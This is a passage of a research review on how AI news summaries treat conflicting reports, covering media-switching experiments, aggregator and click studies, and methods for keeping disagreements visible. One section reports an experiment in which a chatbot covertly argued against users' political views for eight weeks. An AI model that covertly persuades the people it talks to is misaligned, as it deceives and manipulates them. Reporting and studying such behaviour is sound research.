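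Readers' opinions of a summary are a poor substitute for testing what they learned. *PolicyStory* (2025) describes a tool that summarizes Indian policy news from several mainstream outlets. In a small user study, 77.2% of participants found its content trustworthy, most considered it unbiased, and nearly all preferred it to reading several outlets. The results show that people like this kind of product. But someone who has read only the summary cannot know which outlet's account is missing, so their trust is weak evidence that the summary represents a dispute well.

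### Fox News viewers who spent a month with CNN

All of these experiments used short texts. The best evidence on what happens when people change their news sources for weeks comes from television. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN.

In an interview with Picot for *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they explained that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. They randomly selected some of the people who said they would watch CNN for money and paid them $15 an hour to do so for four weeks, ending on 25 September 2020. Viewers had to pass quizzes about the programs to be paid, and on average they got 12.4 of 15 questions right. The paid group had 304 members and the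 unpaid group 459, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The paid viewers watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, or about 23 hours in total.

The two channels emphasized different events. In *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), Broockman said that Fox concentrated on racial protests and gave its viewers almost no information about how American infection rates compared with those of other countries. CNN concentrated on the pandemic and President Trump's mistakes in handling it, but gave much less coverage than Fox to his success in getting the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalize relations with Israel. Broockman and Kalla call it "partisan coverage filtering" when an outlet chooses what to report according to whether it helps the outlet's side.

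After the four weeks, the paid group was 6 percentage points more likely than the unpaid group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. It was also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Its members also came to see the pandemic as more important than the harm done by racial protests, which in Entman's terms is a change in their idea of the main problem.

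Participants' deeper political loyalties hardly changed. Their ratings of Trump fell by about three points on a "feeling thermometer", and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on party identification or on how people voted. Attitudes to policing, race and climate change stayed much the same. This fits an explanation based on new information, because participants learned more and became more moderate on subjects that CNN had covered.

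After watching CNN, the viewers were less inclined to think that Fox would tell them if Trump did something bad, though their opinion of CNN did not improve. They had to watch a second channel to discover what Fox had omitted. Someone who gets all their news from one assistant has no second source to compare it with.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of story choice, because CNN also differed from Fox in tone, presenters and arguments, and people who watched more CNN watched less Fox. The participants were mostly strong conservatives, with an average age of 54, and the researchers did not test a switch from CNN to Fox. The effects may not have lasted. Lempinen reports that after two months most people had returned to their old viewing habits and opinions, while Yale Alumni Magazine describes the later data as inconclusive.

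The experiment is still relevant to assistants because they also select sources, day after day. The study of the 2026 Senate races found that different assistants draw on largely different sources, so a person who always asks the same one is in a similar position to a loyal viewer of one channel. Two assistants probably differ much less politically than Fox and CNN do, since the sites they send people to have similar average slants. Few people will spend 23 hours a month reading AI summaries of politics, so a change of 6 or 7 points from switching assistants would be surprisingly large. On the other hand, Fox viewers knew CNN's political leaning and could allow for it, whereas an assistant's choice of sources has no familiar reputation to guide its users.

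### Covert and open persuasion by a chatbot

Kalla later helped run a longer experiment, this time on AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

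Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. These figures give a sense of scale, but neither condition resembles reading a news summary.

The covert chatbot could influence people only when the policy came up in conversation. Those who seldom talked about it got very little of the treatment, which may partly explain the tiny effect. A news summary, by contrast, is about what the reader wants to know. Unlike the chatbot, it also does not adapt its position to contradict each reader, and many people will find that it confirms what they already think.

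In the open conversation, by contrast, the chatbot was trying to persuade and could respond to a person's objections, which a finished summary cannot do. The outcome was also different. Someone may have held a view on economic policy for years, but nobody has a settled belief about who threw the first bottle at this afternoon's march. Beliefs about new events could be much easier to shift, just as the Fox viewers' beliefs about the pandemic were easier to shift than their votes.

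Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion, because outside a survey nobody has to sit through an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot. This objection applies less to the search experiment, because a search engine shows its summary whether or not the user wants one. Users can still ignore the summary, though. Even among participants whom Xu and colleagues had told to browse the page, only about 1,200 of the 1,608 shown a summary rated its usefulness, a question meant for those who said they had noticed and read it.

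The search summaries had an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this cannot be reliably ranked against the effects of the covert chatbot and the open conversation. The experiments measured different opinions at different times, and standard deviations do not convert into percentage points at a fixed rate. Together, they suggest that a brief text can noticeably change people's answers in a survey taken straight afterwards. Nobody has established how much of that change remains after a week.

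### The comparison that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have made the comparison that matters most for conflicting news, in which people read the same disagreeing reports in full, in a summary that attributes each claim, or in a summary that merges the claims into a single story. Xu and colleagues used balanced sources but only one-sided summaries, and Shu and colleagues compared finished texts but did not include reports that disagreed.

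Such an experiment could use the march as its example. One group would read the police, organizers' and hospital reports in random order. A second would read the attributed summary, and a third the merged summary, in which police "responded" to the bottles by charging the crowd. Participants would then say who started the violence (with "the reports disagree" as an option), how sure they were, and who had made each claim.

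If more people in the third group blamed the marchers, and did so more confidently, the merged summary would have misled them. The result for the second group is harder to predict. Experiments with competing frames suggest that hearing both sides helps people apply their own principles. But readers could also use the attributions to pick the side they already trusted, and supporters of the police and of the marchers would then disagree more.

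The attributed summary might work better than the full reports. Readers given three long articles may skim two or forget which one contained which claim, whereas a 40-word summary that names the speakers is easy to follow. If the summary does work better, that would be a strong argument for AI summaries of disputed events, and studies that score texts against their sources could not have shown it.

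The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance level, researchers need about 16/d² people in each group. An effect as large as the one on attitudes in the search experiment (d = 0.25) would require about 256 people per group. An effect as small as that of the default history summary (d = 0.14) would require about 816 per group, or nearly 2,500 participants across three groups.

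The experiment would also need many news stories, because one side of any single story might be unusually believable. Some stories should cover disputes that evidence later settled, so that researchers could check whether people who read the attributed version accepted the correction more readily than people who read a merged account. A second survey after a week or two would show whether the differences lasted.

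Even a clear result would show only how merging conflicting reports affects readers. Estimating the harm from real products would also require knowing how often assistants do this, which the broadcasters' audit did not measure.

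## Evidence from news aggregators and audience surveys

News aggregators such as Google News, which collect headlines, short extracts and links from many outlets, put rival reports of the same event on one page long before AI summaries existed. Researchers have studied aggregators for years, often by tracking what people read, so they know a fair amount about what happens when a technology company's page comes between readers and outlets. It is less clear how much of this applies when the company replaces the headlines with its own text.

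### When Google News closed in Spain

A Spanish copyright law that took effect in January 2015 let newspapers charge aggregators for showing extracts but did not let newspapers license them for free. In response, Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News on 16 December 2014.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, used the closure of Google News in Spain to estimate how the service had affected its users' reading. They had browsing records from more than 100,000 people there who used Microsoft products. They paired each Google News user with a non-user who read news in the same way after the closure, then compared the 2,317 pairs' reading before it. They matched people on their reading after the closure because both members of a pair then had the same ways of finding news. If they read alike then, they probably had similar tastes,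 so Google News was the likely cause of any earlier difference.

Before the closure, Google News users viewed about 20% more news pages than the users they were matched with, or about 10% more excluding Google News's own home page. They opened 29% more articles but 8.5% fewer of the publishers' home pages. The 20 largest outlets got about as much traffic with Google News as without it, while smaller outlets got about 26% more with it. After the service closed, its users read less breaking news, less hard news and less about subjects their favorite outlets covered poorly.

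Athey and colleagues also measured how people divided their reading among outlets on each topic, using the same concentration index that Zhou and colleagues applied to visits from assistants, but on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a person read only one outlet. On Catalan independence, Google News users averaged 0.80 when they went straight to outlets' sites, 0.79 when they came from a search engine and 0.53 when they came from Google News. With two outlets, 0.80 corresponds to a split of about 89% to 11%, and 0.53 to about 62% to 38%. Reading through Google News was the least concentrated on every topic listed. The same people used all three routes, so the gap isn't simply due to Google News attracting more curious readers, although they may have turned to it when they wanted variety.

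This is good evidence that an aggregator can lead people to read more than one outlet on a disputed subject, but it does not show that they read more than one side. As Athey and colleagues acknowledge, small outlets may offer alternative viewpoints or may mostly copy larger ones, and the browsing data cannot distinguish the two.

Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, studied the same closure with different data and found that it cut daily visits to Spanish news outlets by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at outlets with fewer visits. They also studied Germany, where Google News began requiring publishers' permission in October 2014. The outlets that opted out did not lose a significant number of visits overall, but outlets owned by Axel Springer, a large publisher, lost 8% of their visits.

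### A wider range of outlets, including partisan ones

People who go straight to a news site tend to return to the same one, which in Britain is often the BBC. The Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news diets* describes a study by Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who analyzed a month of browsing data from spring 2017. The BBC supplied almost half of the stories that people reached directly, but only about 15% to 20% of those they reached through search engines, social media or aggregators.

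The more people used these other routes, the more varied their outlets were and the more evenly those outlets were spread across the political spectrum. The same was true when Fletcher and Nielsen compared different weeks for the same person, so differences between people cannot fully explain the result. But few people read widely by any route. The median person used three of the study's 21 outlets during the month.

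Many of the additional outlets were partisan. British law requires the BBC, but not newspapers or news websites, to be impartial, so people who read less of the BBC usually read more from outlets that take sides. Wojcieszak, Menchen-Trevino and colleagues (2022), in *Avenues to News and Diverse News Exposure Online*, found a similar trade-off among 636 American social media users. Search engines and social media brought them more news from outlets that did not share their politics, while direct visits brought the highest proportion of centrist news.

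The largest of these studies, *Post Post-Broadcast Democracy?* (Stier, Mangold and colleagues, 2021), followed more than 7,000 people in six countries for three months in 2019 and compared each person's days with their own average. On a day when someone used search engines twice as often as usual, they read an estimated 28% more articles from 24% more outlets. The number of outlets rose almost as fast as the number of articles, so people were not just reading more of their usual newspaper. Social media and portals such as MSN had similar effects, but the shopping site eBay, which the researchers included as a check, did not.

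Major events could explain part of this pattern, because they send people both to search engines and to more news sites. The study did not test dedicated aggregators, and its tracking software could not record headlines that people read without leaving a platform. Still, the general finding is fairly consistent, and a review by Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, also concluded that the news people reach through such intermediaries is mostly more diverse.

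Assistants may not have the same effect. In the 2025 traffic data, they sent people to far fewer sites than ordinary search did, and a larger share of those visits went to centrist sites. In that respect, an assistant's users may be more like the BBC's direct visitors than like Google News users, except that the BBC's visitors know whose account they are reading.

### What people learn from a preview

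People can read headlines on a news aggregator without opening any of the articles. In *A Little Bit of Knowledge*, Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019) tested what people learn from previews alone. They randomly assigned 990 American adults to three groups. One group read a Washington Post article about a survey on genetically modified food. Another saw a mock Facebook feed with four previews, including one for that article. The third group read nothing.

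Participants then answered six factual questions and estimated how many they had answered correctly. The article contained the answers to five of the questions, and the preview contained three of those five. The published regression results give these figures for a typical participant:

| What people read | Correct answers | Their own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.83 | 2.74 | 0.91 |
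| Preview | 2.06 | 2.66 | 0.60 |
| Full article | 3.71 | 3.73 | 0.02 |

People who read only previews learned a little from them and, on average, overestimated their knowledge slightly less than people who had read nothing. They still thought they knew more than they did, as Anspach and colleagues warn.

The warning applies better to people with a high "need for affect", a tendency to seek out strong emotions. Among people who saw the preview, those with a high need for affect learned no more than the others but were more overconfident. Those at the top of the scale overestimated their score by about one answer. Even that is close to the typical overestimate among people who had read nothing, so the experiment does not show that previews are worse than no news.

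An AI summary could make people more overconfident than a preview does, because it looks complete while a preview is visibly the start of something longer. But a summary may also contain more of the facts, and the people who learned the most in this experiment also judged their own knowledge most accurately.

The quiz covered undisputed facts from a single article, so it did not test whether people knew that sources disagreed. Someone who reads that "police and marchers clashed" could correctly answer where and when the march took place and still wrongly believe that nobody disputes how the violence began.

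### What an aggregator leaves in view

Some of this evidence probably applies to AI summaries. A company that runs a popular page can change which outlets people read, and small outlets depend most on such pages to be found. Google News also weakened editors' control over what readers saw first, since its users visited fewer of the publishers' home pages. An AI summary weakens that control further, because the system also determines which facts from an article come first.

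But an aggregator leaves the disagreement on the page. As Xia and colleagues point out, earlier intermediaries influenced which information people saw, while language models also change how it is presented. For the march, an aggregator might show these headlines, each with its outlet's name:

- Marchers throw bottles at police, injuring 12 officers
- Police charge peaceful march, organizers say
- Hospital treats 31 people after march

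A reader who opens none of the articles can still see that the accounts conflict and which outlet published each. A merged summary hides the conflict and the source of each account, even if it links to all three reports.

Headlines and extracts can also mislead. The first example above states the police account as fact, and a short extract can omit a crucial qualification. Google's snippets about Toyota made three compatible dates look contradictory. But an extract uses the outlet's own words, and a reader who sees several can notice when one outlet is more cautious than the others.

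The studies therefore show that people read more outlets when a page offers several and leaves them to choose, not that technology companies' pages broaden people's news in general. A summary compares the outlets' accounts for readers, and whether it conveys the range of those accounts depends on how it is written.

Services such as AllSides and Ground News label each outlet's political leaning. These labels might help readers allow for an outlet's slant or encourage them to dismiss a report without opening it. The closure and tracking studies cannot show which is more common, because they measured visits to outlets, not how readers judged what they read.

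### Fewer clicks to the sources

Google News led people to open more articles. Google's AI Overviews have the opposite effect.

In *Pew Research Center's Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the American research organization analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI summary, and the typical summary was 67 words long. The table shows what people did after visiting a results page:

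| Next action | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries appeared more often for long searches and for questions, which people might often abandon without clicking anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) therefore reanalyzed the same data, accounting for the type of search and each person's usual habits. The gap remained, and in the paper's model a summary roughly halved the odds of a click, which would lower a 15% chance to about 8%.

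Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that the summaries caused the difference. They also had to repeat the searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

Much stronger evidence has since come from a randomized experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In the experiment, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For some of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would normally produce a summary, this raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search, which means the summaries had reduced clicks by about 38%. On searches that produced no summary, the groups behaved alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

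Agarwal and Sen later updated the reduction to 39.8%. They also found that summaries increased the number of searches without a click by 34.5%, and that links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop and came from a website that pays people to take part in research, so the exact figures may differ for other users. But an experiment and a study of everyday browsing, about a year apart, both found a large drop.

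This matters for conflicting reports because readers usually need to open the sources to discover that a summary has left out a dispute. Few people opened sources even without a summary. In the Pew Research Center data, only 15 of every 100 visits to a page without one led to a click on a result. Opening a single source may not reveal the dispute either, since someone who reads only the police report will find that it supports the summary's account of the bottles. The summaries removed a check that most people were not using, though those who did use it may have had the most doubts.

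These figures all cover every kind of search, of which news is a small part. Only 5% of the AI summaries in the Pew Research Center study linked to news websites. Google may also handle breaking news differently. According to a Define Media Group analysis reported in MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows*, clicks from ordinary search results fell by 42% after Google expanded AI Overviews in May 2025, but breaking-news traffic grew by 103% between November 2024 and early 2026. Searches for such stories often produced Top Stories, a set of links to news articles, instead of an AI summary.

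This is one company's analysis, and major international conflicts account for at least some of the growth. But it suggests that many people who search Google in the first hours of a disputed event, when a summary would be riskiest, still see something like an aggregator. People who ask an assistant get a written answer whatever the story.

Lost clicks could also reduce the number of accounts available to summarize. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% year over year during eight weeks in mid-2025. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, and the company cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews cannot explain all of that decline, because Google introduced them only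 in 2024. Still, if small outlets lose the readers that Google News once sent them, fewer reporters will be available to interview the organizers of a march, whose account may then never be published for an AI system to summarize.

### What people say about use, trust and blame

Three 2025 surveys cited by the EBU found that few people regularly got news from AI assistants. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which covered 48 countries, 7% of all respondents and 15% of those under 25 said they used assistants for news each week. A survey in six countries found that weekly use was 6%. In the United States, 2% of adults said they often got news from chatbots and another 7% said they sometimes did. These figures are more than a year old, and use has probably grown since.

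Survey answers about chatbots also leave out much of what people read. Someone who sees an AI summary above their search results may not think of it as using an assistant or getting news. In March 2025, 58% of the people in the Pew Research Center study made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Many of those searches had nothing to do with news, so the 58% is not an estimate of how many people get news from AI, but it shows that many more people encountered AI summaries than answers about chatbots suggest.

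People may not notice the summaries. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, participants who went two weeks without AI Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches as those who still had them, and most did not work out what the researchers had changed. If people do not miss a summary, they may not remember reading one when a pollster asks. Stier and colleagues used browsing records because, they note, self-reports are especially unreliable when people reach news through an intermediary.

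The best-known figures on trust come from a survey of UK adults by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, which the EBU summarized alongside its audit of assistants. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35. That trust is high given how often the audit found significant problems in assistants' answers.

But the question asked about information in general, so people may have been thinking of a summary of an email or a recipe rather than news. Their answers also don't show how they treat a particular summary, since people who say they are skeptical may accept an answer because checking it takes too long, and even those who report complete trust may check a surprising claim.

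In the survey, 42% of respondents also said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained mistakes, and people held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible. An outlet could therefore lose trust over a sentence it never published. This would be particularly unfair when a summary merges several reports, because the system may introduce an error while combining them even if every report is correct.

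However, the 42% reflects how people predicted they would react if they knew about an error. Outside a survey, many errors probably go unnoticed because so few people open the sources. The damage to outlets' reputations could then be smaller than the survey implies, while more readers would go on believing the error. An experiment could test the prediction by showing people a faulty summary, telling some of them about the mistake and then asking everyone how much they trust the outlet.

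Stated attitudes seem to be somewhat related to behavior. Agarwal and Sen asked participants at the start how comfortable they were with AI tools, and found some evidence that summaries reduced clicks more among those who were more comfortable. The people most comfortable with AI may therefore be the least likely to see the original reports. Neither their answers nor their clicks show whether they knew that the reports disagreed.

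## Tests of methods for keeping disagreement visible

Few readers open the sources behind a summary, so most will miss a disagreement between reports unless the summary includes it. Researchers who have tried to improve how models summarize slanted or conflicting coverage have had two different aims. Some want a single neutral account, while others want the summary to report who said what. These aims conflict when outlets disagree about the slanted part of a report, because removing the slant also removes the disagreement.

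### One neutral account from three slanted ones

In *NeuS*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022) introduced neutral summarization as a task for language models. They collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides, each containing a left, a center and a right report of the same event. Experts at AllSides had written a neutral summary of each set, which served as the reference. Lee and colleagues trained their own system to write a neutral headline before the summary, because they had noticed that headlines reveal an outlet's slant. After a fatal shooting in Portland, for example, a left-leaning outlet's headline mentioned a "suspect" and a "right-wing protester", while a right-leaning outlet's mentioned a "gunman" and a "victim".

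To measure slant, they discard the words in the model's summary that also appear in the expert one. Of those remaining, they keep the words that a published word list rates as clearly positive or negative, and add up their scores for "arousal", or emotional intensity. Suppose a model's summary of the march contains the emotional words "hurt" and "brutal", and the expert summary contains "hurt" but not "brutal". Only "brutal" counts, so if its arousal score is 0.8, the summary scores 0.8. Discarding shared words keeps a summary from scoring higher just because the event was grim. In a check on 50 pairs of summaries, the measure matched human raters' judgments of which was more biased 80% of the time.

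The measure has two weaknesses for conflicting news. A summary that omits one side can still score zero. Careful attribution can also make the score worse, because "Organizers called the charge brutal" contains the charged word "brutal" and a summary that left out the organizers' complaint would not.

Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to reduce slanted selection as well as slanted wording. Their system maps the events in the three articles before it writes:

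1. It finds the events in each article, such as a court denying a request.
2. It labels any moral judgment the article attaches to an event, such as care, harm, fairness or subversion.
3. It links events within each article by time, by cause and by whether one is part of another, and identifies repeated mentions of the same event.
4. It matches events across the articles, which separates those that several outlets reported from those that only one included.

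The summarizing model then uses both this map and the articles. Lei and Huang trained two small models, Llama-2 and LED, on the AllSides summaries, and prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate the map themselves before writing. The table shows results on 307 test sets. Lower scores mean less slant. "Polarization" is their measure of slant in the content, and "arousal" is the word measure from *NeuS*.

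| Model | Polarization, no map | Polarization, with map | Arousal, no map | Arousal, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 | 5.52 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 | 75.9 | 31.8 | 5.34 | 3.60 |
| LED (trained) | 32.0 | 28.1 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2 (trained) | 30.3 | 27.9 | 2.81 | 2.46 |

The map helped every model, but much of the large drop in the GPT models' polarization scores may come from learning what an AllSides summary looks like. Showing GPT-3.5 a single example of an AllSides summary, without any map, cut its score from 77.3 to 44.3, almost three-quarters of the reduction it achieved with the map. The models trained on thousands of examples scored low from the start.

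Human raters also scored six of the systems, this time on scales where higher is better. GPT-4 without the map recovered the most content (97%) and invented the least, but the raters judged its wording the most biased of the six. Llama-2 with the map was rated less biased and recovered 87%. The map had improved Llama-2 on both measures, so making a summary more neutral doesn't always mean losing content. Nearly all the published percentages are fractions with a denominator of 38, 39 or 78, which suggests that the raters saw only about 39 summaries per system.

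### What the neutral version left out

One of Lei and Huang's examples concerns President Trump's 2017 ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The right-leaning article reported Vice President Pence's promise to use "all legal means" to reinstate the ban and protect Americans. The left-leaning article described Trump as challenging the constitutional checks on his power. The center article reported that a court in San Francisco had refused to restore the ban.

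Without the map, Llama-2 repeated the left-leaning article's point about constitutional checks. With it, the model wrote only that a federal court had blocked the ban and denied the administration's request to reinstate it. The arousal score fell from 3.31 to 1.96, and the score for similarity to the expert summary doubled. Lei and Huang count this as a success, and it is for a reader who only wants to know what the court decided. But a reader could not tell from the summary that one outlet had presented the ban as protection and another as a threat to the constitution.

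The improved version scored better, but it also contains an error that neither score reflects. It attributes two decisions to one court, when a judge in Seattle had blocked the ban and an appeals court in San Francisco had then refused to reinstate it. The earlier version correctly placed the first judge in Seattle, although the model's sources did not support that detail. Lei and Huang call it a hallucination because it conflicted with the San Francisco court in the input.

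Lee and colleagues argue, reasonably, that neutral summaries are useful because many readers won't make the effort to compare several slanted articles. On AllSides, though, the neutral summary introduces the three articles and appears on the same page as them. An AI summarizer that shows only the neutral text replaces the articles.

### Telling the model to keep the conflict

The easiest way to preserve a dispute in a summary is to ask for it in the prompt. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) tested this in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, using the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles about Vlad the Impaler's 1462 night raid on the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The articles disagreed about, among other things, whether the raid was a victory or a failed assassination. The researchers' system extracted claims from both articles, paired those that conflicted and wrote a summary using one of four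 prompts. A model judge then scored each summary from 0 to 1.

| What the prompt asked for | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| A diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| The work of a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Each source's claims, with the dispute left unresolved | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain prompt, the model often chose one side's version of events. The gap between 0.47 and the other scores is large, but it comes from one event and one kind of judge. Creanga and colleagues also defined neutrality as attributing each claim to its tradition without endorsing either, which is almost exactly the instruction in the last prompt. That prompt's perfect score therefore mainly shows that the model followed instructions. The historian and diplomat prompts scored nearly as well without explicitly instructing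 the model to preserve disagreement, so the exact wording may not matter much.

The system did the harder part of the job before the prompt, when it found and paired the conflicting claims. The harder part also came before the prompt in the tests by Cattan and colleagues. Naming the type of conflict in the prompt greatly improved the answers, but human annotators had identified the type. An assistant that has just retrieved ten articles would have to identify the type itself.

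A prompt that requires "source A says X, source B says Y" can also make each source look more united than it is. Creanga and colleagues classified the works cited in different Wikipedia editions' articles on another event, the Battle of Posada in 1330. In the Romanian article, 91% of the citations supported the Romanian national narrative. In the Hungarian article, 23% supported the Romanian side and 25% the Hungarian side. A summary that began "Hungarian sources say" would mislead readers about an article that drew on both. The same problem arises when a newspaper quotes both the police and the organizers, so a summary should name the speakers as well as the newspaper.

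Creanga and colleagues warn that preserving a conflict does not make both claims valid. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a summary should report the discrepancy instead of averaging the numbers, but one figure may still be badly wrong. They want future systems to combine this approach with fact-checking to avoid giving false balance to pseudohistory. None of their four prompts explicitly asked the model to weigh the evidence.

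### A separate summary for each side

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) presents a system that summarizes each side of a discussion separately. It takes a Reddit discussion, identifies the main topics and has GPT-4o produce several "agree" and "disagree" opinions on each. It then summarizes each side and writes a merged summary, which it can expand into a news article. Another component highlights sentences it classifies as biased and offers milder versions.

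Showing the two sides separately makes the dispute hard to overlook, but it also forces every view into one of two groups. The police would agree with the statement "marchers started the violence" and the organizers would disagree, but the hospital's answer that it could not say would fit neither group. The instructions for the merged summary are to represent both sides equally, whatever the evidence for each.

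The evaluation does not show whether the summaries represent the discussion faithfully. Ghosh and colleagues describe using a model judge to check faithfulness and coverage qualitatively, but the only scores they report for the summaries are fluency ratings from the writing tool Grammarly. The merged summary scored 85.7, while the one-sided summaries scored 90.2 and 93.5. They caution that these ratings do not measure accuracy or how well a summary preserves the different views.

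The test for opinions measured how much the model's reasons differed in meaning. A model could score well by inventing an argument that nobody in the discussion had made. Diversity is a useful goal in brainstorming, but every view in a news summary must come from a real person or organization.

There is some evidence that readers benefit from seeing other views beside a news text. In *CoNewsReader* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students read social media news with a tool that linked the main points of the news to other users' comments and suggested critical questions. They understood the news better and raised better critical thoughts than they did with an ordinary interface. The study was small, and comments are a poor substitute for rival news reports. The tool also combined several features, so the questions may have contributed as much to the gain as the comments did.

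### Tying each claim to a passage

The strongest test on conflicting news articles comes from Guan, whose system builds the attribution in before it writes. Suppose it receives the three march reports. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. A language model breaks each report into single claims and copies the exact words that support each one. For the police report, a claim might be "Marchers threw bottles first."
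2. Ordinary text matching finds those words in the report. If it can't find them, the system drops the claim.
3. The system groups claims from different reports if each implies the other, and flags pairs that contradict each other.
4. It selects the most important groups, and the model writes sentences from them, each ending with the labels of the claims it used.
5. A checker tests whether the cited passages support every part of each sentence. The system tries to repair sentences that fail and deletes those it can't repair.

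The third step is needed because programs that compare texts by similarity treat "30 killed" and "47 killed" as almost the same statement. The design guarantees that every sentence points to a passage in a source, but the passage may not support the sentence, since the model may have misread it or the checker may be wrong.

Two annotators identified the conflicts in all 245 DiverseSumm stories. They counted a conflict as reported only if the summary stated both sides and attributed each to an article that made the claim. Guan compared the system with a plain model and with Attribute First, an earlier method that selects source passages before writing.

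| System | Differing facts covered | Conflicts reported | Accuracy of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan's system | 58% | 61% | 73% |
| Attribute First | 47% | 22% | 55% |
| Plain model | – | 18% | – |

Guan's system reported 61% of conflicts, a large improvement over the plain model's 18%. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the comparison was not against a weak model. The plain model usually reported one version as if the sources agreed. In an example about a drug recall, the company blamed an outside supplier for an impurity, but government investigators had traced the contamination to the company's own plant. The plain model's summary mentioned only the supplier, while Guan's system flagged the contradiction.

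Even so, the system missed about four conflicts in ten, and its 73% accuracy in naming the source for each side is too low for readers to trust without checking. The annotators also defined conflict narrowly, as two articles giving incompatible values for the same detail of the same event. Disagreements over blame, importance or what should happen next may not count.

In the march example, the system could report the conflict between the police and the organizers but drop the hospital's statement that it could not say how the violence began, the only admission of uncertainty in the coverage. The system scores a claim as more important if it appears in several documents, and it looks specifically for contradictions. The hospital's statement appears in only one report and contradicts neither side.

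The method costs about eight times as much as a plain summary and takes 75 seconds instead of 10, for sets averaging fewer than three articles. But it saves time for anyone who checks the result. In a test on another news dataset, annotators verified a claim in 9 seconds, compared with 31 seconds using the plain model's citations, which pointed to longer passages. Verification took 14 seconds with Attribute First, so most of the saving came from citing a short, exact passage. Products could adopt such citations without the rest of the system. Guan recommends the full method for legal, medical and journalistic review, where people check claims, but not for summaries that readers skim.

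### The Los Angeles Times and the Klan column

A system can attribute both sides and still mislead readers, as the Los Angeles Times discovered in March 2025. The newspaper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, wanted to keep the opinion pages from becoming an "echo chamber", according to Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025). On 3 March the newspaper introduced Insights, a feature that labels an opinion piece's politics, summarizes it and adds opposing views. Deseret News (2025) reported that the newspaper developed it with the technology companies Particle and Perplexity. The newspaper's *L.A. Times Insights* states that its editorial staff do not create the analysis.

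A day after the launch, the newspaper removed the feature from a column by Gustavo Arellano, as TheWrap reported in *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. The column marked 100 years since Ku Klux Klan members were removed from the city council of Anaheim, California. According to The Decoder, Arellano called the Klan's presence a "stain" on the city's history. Under "Different views on the topic", Insights added that local historical accounts occasionally described the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". It also attributed to critics the view that focusing on the Klan's past influence distracted from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city.

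News coverage of the note was not entirely faithful either. In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, managing editor Hector Becerra complained that the media had reported "AI defends KKK" when the note had not defended the Klan. He admitted that the note's awkward wording made it easy to misread. Arellano pointed out that news reports had quoted only part of the note, and drew attention to its last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat". Those words allow the note to be read as a criticism of the local accounts, but it reads more like a defense of the Klan without them.

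The full note still failed, because it created false balance. According to Futurism, Arellano did not think the notes' claims were exactly wrong, so they might have passed a fact-check. Some accounts did play down the Klan's hatred, which is a fact about how people have remembered it. But under the heading "Different views", that fact looks like a respectable position in a debate over whether the Klan was hateful. The attributions to "local historical accounts" and "critics" did not help, because they name nobody whose knowledge or motives a reader could assess.

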